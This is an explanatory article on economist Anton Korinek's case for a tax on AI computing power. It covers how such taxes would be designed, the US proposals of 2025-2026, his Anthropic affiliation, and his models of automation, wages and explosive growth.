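# Anton Korinek on a compute tax to raise revenue and slow automation

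## What is a compute tax, and what did Korinek say about it?

A compute tax is a tax on computing power, in practice the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, which the AI industry calls compute. This power comes from specialized chips in data centers, often tens of thousands in one building. Supporters say the tax could raise public money at a time when AI may shift income from workers to the owners of machines. That shift would lower the labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Supporters also say the tax could slow automation by making it more expensive.

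Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax could serve two classic purposes of taxation, sharing the gains from AI and slowing disruptive growth. The article appeared on May 6, 2026, and MIT's press notice, *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026), keeps its headline and date. Korinek said that half a year earlier people heard about the idea "only in very select circles", but that it had become "much more mainstream in the last three months". PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) repeated his remarks a day later.

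In his remark about the mainstream, Korinek said the idea had moved beyond select circles. He did not claim that it had won over many economists or that it was leading economic discussion. The Journal also spoke to economists at Yale and Stanford who, according to PYMNTS's summary, objected to the tax or thought other remedies might work better.

Other supporters had named the same two purposes, though reporters tend to attribute them to different people. Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar employment’*, which also draws on the Journal article, reports that some proponents want to redistribute AI's wealth, while others want to slow automation with a tax comparable to those on pollution or tobacco. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* also describes disagreement over the goal. Korinek's remark assigns both purposes to one tax, which is a stronger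 claim than either group needs to make.

Korinek has been less enthusiastic about the tax elsewhere. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), a hostile newsletter post, quotes him, without saying when or where he said it, as saying that the tax would bring in only "a little bit of money" and make no great difference. In January 2026, Korinek and Lee Lockwood, also an economist at Virginia, had called taxing compute "self-defeating" in the near term, like taxing steel during the industrial revolution, in *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). They reserve such taxes mainly for what they call Stage 2, when AI systems themselves absorb much of what the economy produces, and advise against them in Stage 1, when labor is losing importance but people are still the main consumers.

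### What the tax would fall on

Much of the argument depends on what a government would count. It could count the hardware a company owns, the processing that hardware performs, or the tokens an AI company sells. A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a word or a piece of one. A model takes in questions and produces answers as tokens, and AI companies often bill by the number. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* explains that writing a short text uses few tokens, while coding, images and video use more. Tokens are only a rough measure of computing, because a large model does far more arithmetic per token than a small one. A tax per token would therefore be divided among companies differently from a tax per unit of processing.

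Writers use "compute tax" to mean different things. In PYMNTS's account of the Journal article, it covers both a tax on companies that run data centers and a tax on people and businesses based on the tokens they use. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, apply it only to the computing power used to train models. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) has no entry under that name, although its taxes on computer equipment, chip imports, cloud computing and tokens all overlap with it. It is clearest to reserve "compute tax" for a tax on owning or using computing hardware, and to use "token tax" for a tax on using AI models, whether it is charged per token or as a share of the price. None of the published reports specifies which of these taxes Korinek meant in May.

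Suppose a company owns a data center whose 25,000 AI chips and the servers around them cost $1 billion. It rents the whole building to an AI developer, which sells a chatbot subscription for $20 a month.

A yearly tax of 2% on the value of the hardware costs the data center's owner $20 million, even if half the chips are idle. The developer doesn't pay the tax directly, though its rent will probably go up, and the subscriber sees no tax on the bill.

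If the government charged ten cents for every hour a chip runs, the tax on all 25,000 chips running day and night for a year would be about $21.9 million, or about $11 million at half use. The law could tax either the owner or the developer renting the chips. Training would be taxed at the same rate as answering questions, so a 90-day training run on every chip would cost $5.4 million in tax before the new model earned any revenue.

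With a token tax of 5% on the price, the developer adds $1 to the $20 subscription and passes it to the government, much as a shop does with sales tax. Nothing is taxed at the data center, so training goes untaxed until the finished model has paying users, and chips used to forecast the weather or render films go untaxed too. If the tax were charged per token instead, the developer would owe more tax for heavy users than for light ones, and would have to absorb the difference or give up its flat monthly price. If the developer moved its computing to another country, a tax on domestic hardware or processing would no longer apply, but a token tax could still apply to subscriptions sold at home.

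Ramzanali's catalog sorts the legal payers similarly. Data center operators, owners, investors and cloud providers pay taxes on data centers. Operators, importers and exporters pay taxes on chips. AI companies and enterprise users pay another group of taxes, which includes token taxes.

Whoever legally owes the tax may not end up bearing its cost, which tends to fall on those with the fewest alternatives. An owner who owes $20 million can try to raise the rent, the developer can try to raise the subscription price, and a chip maker facing weaker demand may have to cut its prices.

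### The distinctions economists draw

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the technical paper behind their January article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) judge each proposed AI tax by whether it falls on a stock or a flow, on a business input or final consumption, and on normal returns or rents.

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, and a flow is an amount that passes over a period. A car's annual registration fee falls on a stock, since the owner owes it even if the car never leaves the garage, while fuel tax falls on the flow of driving. Similarly, a tax on chips falls on a stock, and a tax on processing or tokens falls on a flow. The two kinds of tax differ most when machines stand idle. This difference shrinks over several years, because few companies buy chips they don't expect to run, and a tax on running chips makes them less worth buying.

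Flour is final consumption when a household buys it and a business input when a bakery buys it to make bread. If the government taxes the bakery's flour and then the bread, it taxes the flour twice. The bakery may also change its recipes or methods just to avoid the tax, which wastes effort. Economists use the term production efficiency for the principle that taxes should not distort firms' choice of inputs, so goods that firms use in production should go untaxed. The principle goes back to a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Value-added taxes, which most rich countries have but the United States does not, follow it by crediting businesses for the tax they pay on their purchases.

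Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax consumer chatbots and exempt AI that firms use in manufacturing or research. In the example above, a student would pay the extra dollar on the subscription and an accounting firm would not, even if both used the same chips. A tax on hardware can't be limited to consumers in this way, because the data center's owner pays it when buying the chips, before anyone knows who will use them.

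An economic rent is a return above the normal return, which is the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile. Suppose a food truck costs $100,000, and a buyer could earn 6% a year on other investments of similar risk. The truck is worth buying only if it brings in at least $6,000 a year after all costs, including a wage for the owner's own time. That $6,000 is the normal return. If one owner holds the only permit outside a stadium and makes $30,000 a year, the other $24,000 is rent. A government could take half of that rent and the owner would still run the truck, but if it took half of the $6,000 from ordinary trucks, fewer people would buy them.

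A tax on the value of hardware falls on normal returns as well as rents, because the owner owes it even when the data center earns only a normal return. Rents in the AI industry may lie elsewhere, such as with chip makers that have few competitors or companies that hold datasets nobody can replicate. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on the rents of compute's producers as a separate question from a tax on its owners, and a more promising one. They also warn that a high profit can be the reward for a risk that didn't pay off for most people who took it, in which case taxing the profit discourages future risk-taking.

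Governments tax some things to raise money and others because they want less of them. A general sales tax works best when shoppers keep buying as before, whereas a tax of several dollars on a pack of cigarettes, which Reason Foundation offers as a comparison, is meant to discourage smoking. Among taxes meant to discourage something, the corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, has the firmest theory behind it. It charges people for the harm they do to others, ideally by an amount equal to that harm. Korinek has both aims for a compute tax, raising revenue to share gains and discouraging the use of compute to slow disruptive growth.

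How much a tax raises revenue or changes behavior depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when its price or tax changes by one percent. If a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts sales by 4%, the elasticity is 0.4 in size, and the tax raises a good deal of money from people who keep smoking. If sales fell by 20%, the tax would change habits more and collect much less. Gordon and Patel point out that the same trade-off applies to a tax on AI, since a tax that sharply cuts AI use also shrinks its own base.

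A tax can also change which technologies people develop, for example by favoring those that raise demand for workers. Economists call this use of policy steering. The tax usually proposed for this is a robot tax, on owning or operating machines that replace workers, an idea Bill Gates made famous in 2017. Korinek and Lockwood focus on revenue and leave most questions of behavior aside, but they briefly remark that the argument for steering with a robot tax also applies to taxes on compute or tokens.

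### Korinek's career and his employer

Korinek trained under the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, and the two have since written together on technology and inequality. He spent his early career studying financial crises. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he decided in 2015 to work on the economic consequences of AI instead, with AI improving quickly and a new child at home. He told his future colleagues at Virginia about the change before he joined them, and he now holds posts in the economics department and at the Darden School of Business. He addressed taxation early in this work, writing in a law journal of a "fundamental dilemma for taxation" that he saw coming (Korinek, 2020).

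Korinek writes about AI far more capable than today's. He and Lockwood define transformative AI as machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work. He also writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, with or without a robot body.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, named Korinek to its ten-member Economic Advisory Council. Hendrick reports in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* that he took no pay, to keep his independence as a researcher. The January article with Lockwood disclosed his council seat and stated that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review its recommendations. On March 11, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that he was joining its Economic Research team, on leave from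 the university, to lead work on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity.

When Korinek spoke to the Journal in May, he worked for Anthropic, a company that a compute tax or a token tax would hit. PYMNTS introduced him only as a professor on leave. In October 2025, Anthropic's policy staff wrote in *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) that these taxes "deserve serious study, even though they would directly impact Anthropic's revenue and profitability". They credited the proposals to Korinek and Lockwood, identified Korinek as a council member, and listed the taxes under scenarios in which AI causes measurable wage declines and job losses. They did not adopt the taxes as company policy.

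It is hard to say how Korinek's job at Anthropic might bias his views on a compute tax. An employee who speaks well of a tax on his employer seems to be going against its interest. But the employer also has a financial stake in the tax's design, and Korinek and Lockwood's January advice to exempt hardware and business use would leave an AI developer's training runs and its sales to other companies untaxed. They gave that advice before Korinek joined Anthropic, and they based it on a principle that public finance economists had accepted for decades before the company existed.

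## How did taxing compute enter mainstream US debate?

Korinek's remark, made in early May 2026, implies that people heard of the idea "only in very select circles" around November 2025 and that it became more mainstream over the three months from early February.

ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), a critique from a technology think tank, traces the idea of taxing compute to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who proposed a tax on robots in 2017. Gates argued that robots would displace workers and shrink the tax base, so the government would need another source of revenue. Supporters of a compute tax now make much the same argument about AI.

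### The select circles of 2025

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was an early supporter of a token tax. He told Axios in 2025 that it was not in his economic interest but would be "a reasonable solution to the problem", according to *There's a Long-Shot Proposal to Protect California Workers From AI*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, puts his suggested rate at 3% of the revenue from using AI models.

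On October 14, 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that drew on a symposium it had held in Washington. The list's nine headings ranged from worker training to sovereign wealth funds and included taxes on compute or token generation. Anthropic followed Korinek and Lockwood in assigning the token tax to Stage 1 and taxes on compute and other hardware to the later Stage 2.

The Tax Foundation, a research group that favors broad tax bases and low rates, criticized both Korinek and Lockwood's ideas and a report by Senator Bernie Sanders together. Sanders had proposed excise taxes (taxes on a particular good or activity) on technology that automates work. All of this was public, but "select circles" fairly describes a company symposium, two economists and a few tax specialists.

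### The proposals of spring 2026

The public record contains few dated events from the three months Korinek had in mind. In March Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, called on the government to "stop taxing labor" and tax AI instead. The government would have to replace a lot of revenue, since individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of the federal total, according to Angelo (2026) in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*. In April Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, announced a plan for direct payments to Americans, job training and government oversight of AI, as Axios reported in *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). On May 6 the Journal published an article that, in Business Report's summary, described a "once-fringe idea" moving into the mainstream.

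Most of the well-known proposals followed within weeks. BeInCrypto's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* reported that by May 18 the billionaire investor had proposed a federal charge on tokens, which he compared to a sales tax. On May 27 Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for a tax on data centers' energy use. Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, offered it as a first step in a wider overhaul of the tax code, including a wealth tax. A day later Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed pairing an AI tax with a public jobs program. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, modeled the program on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression.

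Candidates for state and federal office took up the idea too. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator then seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate, shared her plan for a new tax on corporate AI use with the news site NOTUS (*AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity*). In California, Tom Steyer's campaign promised to ask voters to approve a token tax (*Tom Steyer Unveils "A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era" Plan*). In the technology industry, Weinberg wrote in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* that his own company, the search firm DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay the tax. By June, Wossnig (2026) could say in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a paper that models different taxes on automation, that the question had moved into mainstream politics.

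Most of the public evidence for Korinek's claim appeared after he made it. He may have been relying on conversations with economists and officials, which leave no dated record. Anyone who checked in early May would have found only Yang, a few candidates and companies, and a newspaper article, but the claim looked much stronger by the end of the month.

### What each proponent would tax

| Proponent | What the tax falls on | Rate | Use of the money |
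|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | AI, in place of labor | Unspecified | Replacing taxes on labor |
| Cuban (BeInCrypto) | Tokens, at commercial providers; open-source models and local use exempt | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Federal debt, or programs to deal with AI's disruptions |
| Warren | Energy used by data centers | Unspecified; larger data centers pay more | Health care, education, a jobs guarantee, unemployment insurance |
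| Casar, in May | Tokens and the computing power behind them | Adjustable; higher for AI used by big corporations | A public jobs program |
| McMorrow (NOTUS) | Large corporations' use of AI | Unspecified | Apprenticeships |
| Weinberg | Charges for tokens | 10%, as an example | Displaced workers, in ways to be settled later |
| Steyer (Tom Steyer's campaign) | Corporate AI use, per unit of data | A fraction of a cent | A state wealth fund |

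Few of these proposals are compute taxes in the strict sense. Casar's May proposal partly qualifies, because he wanted to measure the computing power used to train and run models as well as the tokens, so that companies couldn't game the token count. Yang's qualifies if *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel 2026) correctly describes it as a tax on computing power. Warren's comes close, since more computing uses more electricity, but her tax would also apply to the power used for cooling, and data center owners could pay less by buying more efficient chips. The others are token taxes.

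Weinberg's token tax would add 10% to the price, while Cuban's would add at most 50 cents per million tokens. For a model priced at $10 per million tokens, Weinberg's surcharge would add $1 and Cuban's tax at most 50 cents. For a model priced at 50 cents per million, Weinberg's would add five cents, while Cuban's could nearly double the price. Cuban expected his tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which would require 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year at his maximum rate and more at any lower rate.

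Accounts of McMorrow's plan differ. NOTUS describes one tax that pays for her AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund, and Wossnig also says the token tax pays for the fund. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes two separate charges. Companies that automate jobs away would pay for retraining and apprenticeships, while a token tax on all companies using AI would support Medicaid and SNAP, the federal food assistance program. Under this version, an employer that used AI heavily without laying anyone off would owe only the token tax.

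Several of these plans single out business use of AI, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt. McMorrow and Steyer would tax companies' use, and Casar wanted a higher rate for big corporations than for individuals. A likely reason is that candidates would rather not tax voters' own use of chatbots.

### Revenue, slower automation, or both

McMorrow, Steyer and Warren mainly want money to spend on workers and public services. Warren complains that the tax code rewards companies for replacing people, but she would address that with higher taxes on corporations and capital gains. She expects the energy tax to leave the country competitive in AI.

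Yang focuses more on how taxes change behavior. According to the JBizNews reprint, he reasons that governments use taxes to discourage things, so a government worried about jobs should stop discouraging employment. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the Journal that a compute tax was worth considering as a way to slow automation. Cuban also wants to change behavior, specifically energy use. He thinks the tax would push AI providers toward efficiency gains worth more to them than the tax costs.

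Of the politicians, Casar came closest to Korinek's two purposes of raising revenue and slowing automation. He wrote that the tax should "slow down job loss" and fund a jobs program. He called slower adoption of AI by big companies "a feature as much as a bug" because it would give workers more time to adapt.

Weinberg mainly wants to raise revenue and treats any effect on hiring as a bonus. His 10% tax roughly matches what he says employers pay in payroll taxes, so it would slightly reduce the incentive to replace a worker with AI. His main argument is that the government should start collecting the tax before deciding how to spend it, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs, or when, and debating the right form of support will only delay collection. He would put the money in a fund outside the normal budget, reserved by law for displaced workers, and let Congress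 choose later between, say, longer unemployment benefits and retraining.

### The opposition in May and June

Organizations began responding two days after Warren's article, when City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, published *Elizabeth Warren's AI Tax Mistake* (2026) on May 29. Independent Women also responded to Warren on June 4 with *Why We Don't Need to Tax AI* (2026). The next day, two Tax Foundation staff, Bunn and Muresiano (2026), criticized most of the ideas then in circulation in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*. ITIF's critique appeared on June 8, and Michel's, for the libertarian Cato Institute, on June 18. Also in June, Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, published his Economic Forces post.

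Opponents used the name "compute tax" more readily than supporters did. Albrecht and Reason Foundation used it in their titles, and ITIF referred to taxing compute in its title, while McMorrow, Steyer and Weinberg all wrote or spoke of a token tax. A reader who followed the debate through the critics could easily overestimate how many people had proposed taxing chips and data centers.

Opposition in Congress was less uniform. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, opposed a tax in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (June 29, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". Roll Call found little momentum behind any of the dozens of AI bills in Congress.

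### What lawmakers had introduced by December

On August 6, Rep. Greg Casar and two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, or sell access to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). The bill does not tax computing power, which Casar's May proposal had included. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, describes a tax on the value of the tokens a company sells or on its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher.

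Osmonbekov gives the starting rates as 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%, with both rising as unemployment rises. A company that sold $100 million of tokens and had no other AI revenue would owe $3 million, the larger of the $2 million token calculation and the $3 million revenue calculation. The token calculation would be larger only if the tokens' value were more than one and a half times the company's revenue, which might happen if the company sold them far below the value the law assigned. For most companies, the best-known token tax in Congress would probably work as a 3% revenue tax, the same rate Amodei had suggested.

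Congress's official entry for the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again with a new one.

Other federal proposals went after data centers. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes three from July and August:

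- Senator Mark Warner's bill would end an immediate tax deduction for investment in data centers.
- Senator Ron Wyden's draft would end the same deduction and other tax breaks, and add a tax on the gross receipts of data center operators. Wyden asked the public how to spend the money, though he wanted to give priority to people harmed by AI's economic effects.
- Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. Salinas expects $1.76 billion a year in total, for uses such as affordable housing and the cleanup of hazardous waste.

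Sanders's June bill for public ownership of AI companies belongs to a different family of policies.

New Jersey state senator Troy Singleton introduced a bill that would require companies that replace workers with AI to pay into a retraining fund. This would charge companies for layoffs but would not tax computing. By contrast, the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state legislators, has one called *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* that would bar states from singling out AI for taxes, including taxes on computing power.

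By December 2026, neither the federal government nor any state appears to have enacted a new tax specifically on AI compute or tokens. Local governments collect ordinary property tax from data centers, and Bunn and Muresiano note that Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because of this revenue. But many existing tax rules favor the industry. Ramzanali lists sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions for data centers, along with the federal deduction that Warner and Wyden want to end.

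### Mainstream in what sense?

Korinek was right if "mainstream" means getting attention, especially from Democratic politicians. The public seems receptive too. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, and a June poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. Neither result shows support for taxing computing power in particular, since people can favor taxing big technology companies without having a view on what the tax should be based on.

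Economists' views changed much less. Johnson's support is notable, but Leddy reports that in August the Brookings economists Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon warned that a specific tax on AI would probably do far less than its supporters hope. Leddy also reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, which wants to tax AI's gains more heavily, recommended changes to capital gains and corporate taxes. Wossnig describes the International Monetary Fund as similarly cautious about singling out AI.

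Bill Gates came out for a tax on AI tokens in August, nine years after he proposed a robot tax. The New York Times still called the issue a "somewhat obscure debate among politicians and economists", in a passage reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

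## What does Korinek's research say about growth and wages?

Korinek's work on AI began with the question of whether a new technology can make a country richer but its workers poorer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), he and Joseph Stiglitz concluded that it can. If an innovation raises total output and money can be redistributed without waste, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But markets don't arrange that compensation, and without it some workers may be worse off than they would have been without the innovation.

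Korinek and Stiglitz described two ways innovation can widen inequality. Innovators can earn rents, for example from a patent or a head start over competitors. Innovation also shifts demand for different kinds of labor, which changes wages even for people who never use the new technology.

Suppose the businesses in a town pay 100 typists $50,000 a year each, or $5 million. An inventor patents a machine that does all of this work for $1 million a year in running costs, and charges the businesses $4.5 million a year. The businesses save $500,000 and the inventor makes $3.5 million. The typists find other jobs at $40,000, so together they lose $1 million, and their arrival may push down pay for people already in those jobs. The town as a whole gains $3 million a year. The inventor could make up the typists' loss and keep $2.5 million, but has no reason to. When the patent expires, competition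 may drive the price down toward $1 million, which passes the inventor's rent to the businesses and their customers, while the typists still earn $40,000.

Korinek and Stiglitz argued that, under plausible conditions, a government could pay for compensation with taxes that don't discourage useful activity. (They later argued for steering as well, in *Steering Technological Progress*.) They showed that workers can lose, but not how likely that is with AI or how soon it might happen. Korinek tries to answer those questions with his later models.

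### The race between automation and capital

Technology has mostly raised wages since the industrial revolution. In *Transformative AI*, the slides of a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) attributes this to the scarcity of labor. People could build more machines but not more workers, so labor was the bottleneck. AI and robots that do human work would make labor reproducible too.

Korinek and Suh (2024) model this idea in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all work into tiny tasks that never change. Teaching an economics class, for instance, involves recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. New occupations are new combinations of old tasks. Korinek and Suh rank the tasks by complexity, ideally measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground is easy for people but takes far more computing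 than adding up a spreadsheet. At any moment, machines can do every task below some level of complexity and none above it, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves.

The tasks in the model are complements, so doing more of one can't make up for neglecting another. A restaurant with ten robot cooks and one waiter gains little from an eleventh cook but a lot from a second waiter. Automation can therefore raise wages, because when machines are plentiful, the work that only people can do limits output, and employers will pay more for it.

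A small economy shows how far this goes. Suppose there are 100 workers and 400 machines, and a machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do at all. Workers earn $10 an hour before any automation. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, hourly output is

$10 ÷ (a²/400 + (1 − a)²/100)

where *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do. The formula holds until *a* reaches 80%, after which output stays the same. The wage is whatever one more worker would add to output.

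| Share of tasks automated | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $10.00 | 100% |
| 20% | $1,538 | $15.15 | 98% |
| 50% | $3,200 | $25.60 | 80% |
| 60% | $4,000 | $25.60 | 64% |
| 70% | $4,706 | $19.93 | 42% |
| 80% or more | $5,000 | $10.00 | 20% |

Early on, automation puts idle machines to work and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so wages rise. But it also crowds workers into fewer and fewer tasks. Once about 55% of tasks are automated, this crowding outweighs the gains, and wages fall while output keeps growing. At 80%, the 400 machines cover 80% of the tasks and the 100 workers cover 20%, so there are five machines or five workers for every percentage point. Human work is then no scarcer than machine work and earns the same. In general, labor stops being scarcer than machines when the share of automated tasks reaches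 machines' share of all machines and workers, here 400 out of 500.

Now suppose investors have doubled the number of machines to 800 by the time automation reaches 80%. Output is then $8,333 and the wage is $27.78, because with more machines, the remaining human tasks are a bottleneck again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages fall when automation gets too far ahead, and further investment raises them again.

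Once machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer raises wages, because there is no human-only task left for them to make valuable. The wage is then $10 whether there are 400 machines, 800, or eight million.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

The results therefore depend heavily on whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and the outcome depends on the speed of automation relative to saving. Under their long-run formula, with the values from their simulations, wages grow fastest when the set of tasks only humans can do shrinks by 9% a year. Below that rate, faster automation increases wage growth. Above 18% a year, wages fall to the level of machines and stay there.

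In their business-as-usual scenario, human-only tasks shrink by 1% a year. As a result, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise nearly as fast. The exact thresholds come from a very simple model and shouldn't be taken literally. But in an economy like the one in this scenario, a compute tax that slowed automation would also slow wage growth.

But the human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests that the tasks people can do have a limit. In that case machines can eventually do all of them, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate two versions, based on a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year version, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years. Wages don't fall to zero, because workers can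 still do what machines do, but in these simulations they fall to a little over a third of their starting level. Output growth settles at 18% a year, because machines can now make more machines without workers.

In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of the economy but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first, as in the five-year scenario, but begin to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. In the fourth year, a government couldn't easily tell whether the collapse was permanent. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes from the differences between these scenarios that policy has to be able to adapt. According to UVA Darden, he has also said that the scenario with AGI in two to five years is probably closest to what the leading AI companies predict.

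Several extensions of the model change the picture for wages:

- Society may keep some jobs for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and call these "nostalgic jobs". With enough of them, wages can keep growing.
- Some inputs, such as minerals, can't be reproduced. If these earn 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because scarce materials hold back the building of machines.
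- Workers differ in skill. If automation reaches the less complex jobs first, a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the floor.
- AI may automate research, which makes both workers and machines more productive. The floor under wages then rises, possibly very fast.

Korinek and Suh also work out what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, it would leave automation alone for the first 14 years and hold it back after that. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the country gives up almost everything it could have produced. This result is the best support in the model for slowing automation, though it only supports doing so late.

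This exercise also doesn't quite support a compute tax, because the government limits only which tasks machines may do, and people keep investing in machines for the tasks still allowed. A compute tax makes some of the machines more expensive, so it could slow both automation and the investment that keeps wages up.

Which effect is larger depends on timing, as another of the extensions shows. If a breakthrough suddenly makes a large block of office work automatable but few of the necessary chips exist, each new chip replaces workers and earns as much as they did. Chip owners then get very high returns, and wages fall as displaced workers move into other jobs. Once machines do the whole block, further chips make its output cheaper and raise the value of everything else, including the remaining human work. Wages then recover, while the return on chips drops until it matches the return on other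 capital. A tax that slowed the buildup of chips would therefore support wages during the decline but hold them back during the recovery. The high returns would be attractive to tax, but they would last only until investors had built enough chips, which Korinek and Suh think might take a long time.

The basic version of the model has a single representative household that owns all the machines and does all the work. When wages collapse, this household gets richer because its income from machines rises by more than its wages fall, so there is no need for a tax. Falling wages become a problem only when some people own the machines, others live on their pay, and moving money between them is difficult, which is the problem Korinek and Stiglitz had started with.

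### AI that improves AI

Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that machines that make more machines are enough to speed up growth dramatically. Machines that improve themselves could speed it up further. Whether this leads to explosive growth depends on whether advances in AI add researchers fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

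In explosive growth, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. An economy that doubles every 12 months is growing exponentially. But if each doubling takes only 80% as long as the last, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 60 months. Output would be infinite after five years, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could reach one, so a singularity in a model is best read as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or materials, limits it.

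*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, describes two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

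Explosive growth may take surprisingly little automation. In a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four economists put the threshold at 13% of tasks, if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth. Where automation happens also matters, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in computer hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services.

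Korinek told Cole that if AI research were fully automated, there might be a singularity "within as little as three years". He didn't give the assumptions behind that number in the interview. The paper's abstract and the column both give a less extreme figure of six years, which comes from a simple simulation. The simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, so the six years begin only once AI can do all software research.

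The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. It assumes that plentiful AI work can substitute fairly easily for scarce human work, an assumption Korinek and Suh reject in most of their own model. If the restaurant can't replace its waiter, adding more robot cooks won't make it grow. Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth is still possible with bottlenecks, provided AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy only slightly over the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth.

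Ord, a philosopher who has examined the same mathematics, argues that singularities are harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He emphasizes the time each pass through the loop takes, for example to train a new model and put it to work on the next one. He also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

If a few years of AI research can set off growth of this kind, a government would have little time to react, which is an argument for having a compute tax ready to slow that growth. But the same loops mean that a tax on the computing power used for research would reduce growth far more than an ordinary tax of the same size.

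### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more practical model through its Anthropic Institute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the United States and the years to 2030, but unlike the earlier work, it accounts for the time it takes people who lose one job to find another.

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62% have cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The others include construction workers and electricians, and AI doesn't affect their work directly. The model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

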